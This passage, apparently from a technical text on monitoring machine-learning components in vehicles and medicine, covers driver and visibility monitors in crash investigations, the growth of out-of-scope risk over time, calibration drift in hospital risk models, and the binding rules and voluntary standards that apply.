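
A better context monitor could not have made the Philadelphia driver a reliable fallback. The investigators found that she was impaired by alcohol, that cannabis may have made the impairment worse, and that she was probably distracted by her phone. Ford's driver monitor could detect distraction but not impairment. It gave a warning only after the driver had looked away continuously for more than 5 seconds, and a brief glance at the road reset the timer. It also could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. An alarm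 that relied on her to respond might have achieved nothing, so the car would have needed to slow down by itself.

The second investigation is about a monitor that may not work well enough. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, covers an estimated 2.4 million Tesla vehicles. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system relies on cameras alone, and a separate function is supposed to detect when glare, dust or similar conditions reduce what the cameras can see. NHTSA identified nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before the impact.

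In June 2024, Tesla began developing an update to this function. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA moved the case to its next stage in March 2026, it had no information on when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA had not yet decided whether there was a defect, and it believed that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

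An independent source might have given earlier warning in some of these conditions. For example, calculating the sun's position could predict glare when the sun is low and directly ahead, but it would not reveal dust or smoke. Even a correct alarm helps only if the driver has time to react or the car can slow down safely in poor visibility.

### The out-of-scope probability over time

A specification can become outdated over months and years as authorities introduce new signs, workshops fit different cameras, and manufacturers sell cars to new groups of customers. Kläs and colleagues therefore treat the out-of-scope probability as a function of time, p_OOS(t), which rises from the moment engineers collect their data. The 0.0005 in their stop sign calculation is the value of p_OOS(t) at one chosen time.

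The following figures are invented to show the effect. Suppose tests give an upper bound of 0.0012 on the recogniser's failure rate inside the valid context, p_OOS starts at 0.0002, and it rises by 0.0001 a year. With the failure bound from the earlier calculation, and without any monitors, the result is:

| Years since data collection | p_OOS | Bound on the overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |
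| 3 | 0.0005 | 0.0017 |
| 6 | 0.0008 | 0.0020 |
| 8 | 0.0010 | 0.0022 |

The recogniser reaches the target of 0.002 after six years even though the software hasn't changed. The engineers must finish collecting new data, testing and updating the cars before then.

A steady rise is only a rough model, because some changes are sudden. Suppose the authorities introduce a redesigned stop sign and replace 1 per cent of all stop signs each month. If the recogniser fails on every new sign, the failures would use up the remaining margin of 0.0006 in about two days. An annual review would be too slow to catch this, so the engineers would need to hear about the redesign before the first new sign goes up.

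A useful maintenance plan therefore combines regular reviews with reviews triggered by particular events:

| Event | What engineers should check |
|---|---|
| Authorities announce a new sign or traffic rule | Labels, sign catalogue and affected junctions |
| A workshop fits a different camera or windscreen | Image quality, and the calibration of the monitor |
| The manufacturer enters a new market | Signs, roads, weather and driver behaviour there |
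| Developers retrain the model | All earlier test results, including those for old conditions |
| Alarms become more or less frequent | Whether the context, the component or the monitor has changed |

A fall in the number of alarms is also worth investigating, because a broken sensor can cause it. Regular reviews are still necessary to catch gradual changes that happen without any noticeable event. At each review, engineers can label a fresh random sample of images and compare the error rate with the one from the original test.

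### Widening the valid context

Widening the limits in the specification removes alarms and makes p_OOS look smaller, but it adds no evidence about the new conditions, because the test results still describe the old ones. People may be tempted to do it when alarms are frequent and the component seems to work well.

Suppose engineers want to raise the rain limit for the stop sign recogniser from 2.5 to 5 mm per hour, and 1 per cent of encounters in the wider context would be in this heavier rain. They have a failure bound of 0.0012 for the old conditions and a p_OOS of 0.0005. To stay within the overall target of 0.002, the failure rate x in the heavier rain has to satisfy

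(1 − 0.0005) × (0.99 × 0.0012 + 0.01 × x) + 0.0005 ≤ 0.002

which gives x ≤ 0.031, or about 3 per cent. To show this with 99.99 per cent confidence, the engineers need about 290 independent test images of stop signs in that rain without a single miss. If the recogniser misses some, they need more. Several images of the same junction in the same shower would not count as independent. Combining two bounds again lowers the overall confidence slightly.

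The engineers then have to test the monitor near the new limit and check that the fallback works in heavier rain. If they retrain the recogniser to handle the rain, they must also repeat the tests for dry roads, because the new model may make different errors there.

Brettin and colleagues describe a procedure by Hans and colleagues for adding a region to the area where a remotely driven vehicle may operate. The engineers first analyse local features such as speed limits, then predict how often the radio connection will fail there. Next, they test the connection, the vehicle system and the remote operators. The region becomes part of the ODD only if all three are ready. Monitoring continues, and if something changes, the vehicle goes into a minimal risk state until somebody has assessed the change. This is cautious, but it could cause many unnecessary stops in a large fleet.

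### Nine years of hospital admissions

Hospital records are useful for studying gradual change because they cover many years and hospitals eventually learn what happened to most patients. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) used records from US veterans' hospitals to build seven models that predicted which patients would suddenly lose kidney function in hospital. They trained the models on admissions from 2003 and tested them, without updating them, on admissions from the next nine years.

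All seven models remained good at *discrimination*, which means predicting higher risks for the patients who went on to develop the condition than for those who did not. But their *calibration* worsened. A model is well calibrated if, among patients with a predicted risk of 10 per cent, about 10 per cent develop the condition. Over the years, the models increasingly overestimated the risk, especially the regression models, which use fairly simple formulas. The overestimate stayed small for the random forest and the neural network.

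The overestimate grew mainly because of a change in how often patients developed the condition. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 10 per cent, but only 70 of them fall ill. The model may still rank patients correctly, so a monitor that checks only the ranking would not raise an alarm. But a doctor who starts treatment at a predicted risk of 10 per cent would now treat patients whose real risk is 7 per cent.

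The study used old records, so it did not test whether a monitor would have raised an alarm in time or whether doctors would have responded well. Still, it supports monitoring the quantity people use to make decisions. A hospital that uses the predicted percentages has to compare them with recent outcomes. It can then correct the percentages, but it should test the correction on patients whose records were not used to calculate it.

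Time alone does not determine how quickly a model gets worse. In the hospital tests by Nguyen and colleagues, accuracy hardly changed over the years but clearly fell on patients of other ages. A fixed expiry date would have been unnecessarily strict if only time had passed, and might have come too late if the patients' ages had changed.

### Binding rules and guidance

The rules and standards on monitoring differ in legal force. The following table summarises the main texts for vehicles and aircraft:

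| Text | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Binding for vehicle approval in countries that apply it | Detecting the limits of automated lane keeping, handing over, and stopping if the driver does not respond |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding for EU approval of fully automated vehicles | Safe responses at the edge of the ODD, and reports on safety in service |
| German regulation on remote driving (StVFernLV) | Binding in Germany | A defined operating domain and a minimal risk manoeuvre |
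| US Standing General Order on crash reporting | Binding on the companies it names | Reports of certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Voluntary standard | Hazards from the limits of a function, including those found in service |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Voluntary specification | Safety of AI in road vehicles, including measures during operation |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Voluntary standard | A safety case that developers keep current with data from operation |
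| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Development and monitoring of machine learning in aviation |

A voluntary standard can become binding through a contract or a law that refers to it. Courts and regulators may also use such a standard to judge whether a manufacturer took reasonable care.

The binding rules often leave the technical design open. The German regulation requires an operating domain that covers geography, network coverage, weather, time and traffic. It also requires a function that performs a minimal risk manoeuvre but, as Brettin and colleagues point out, does not specify in detail how the function must work. BSI Flex 1886, which is guidance, is more demanding because it calls for enough on-board self-driving ability to carry out the manoeuvre safely when the connection fails.

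ISO 23793-1 treats the minimal risk manoeuvre as part of the automated driving system, while Brettin and colleagues want a dedicated system to perform it. A dedicated system has an advantage if the driving system is already outside its ODD, but also needs its own valid context and its own tests.

The UN's vehicle forum has also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems. The United States does not apply the UN approval regulations, and its crash reporting order does not require a context monitor. The NTSB found no federal requirement to record data on partial automation, and in March 2026 it recommended that the regulator introduce one. Without such records, investigators may not be able to determine what the system detected or which limits it was using. Ford's cars, for example, did not record the speed limit the system had detected.

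In the EASA guidance for aviation, Valentin and colleagues identify three things to monitor at run time: the model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. They mark several of the objectives behind this list as "anticipated".

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale, but these duties did not yet apply in October 2026. For cars and aircraft, the Act mostly leaves the requirements to the laws for those sectors. EU law on medical devices already requires manufacturers to collect and assess experience from use. In the United States, a manufacturer of medical software can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan that describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. An update that follows the approved plan does not need a new application, though a change outside it may.
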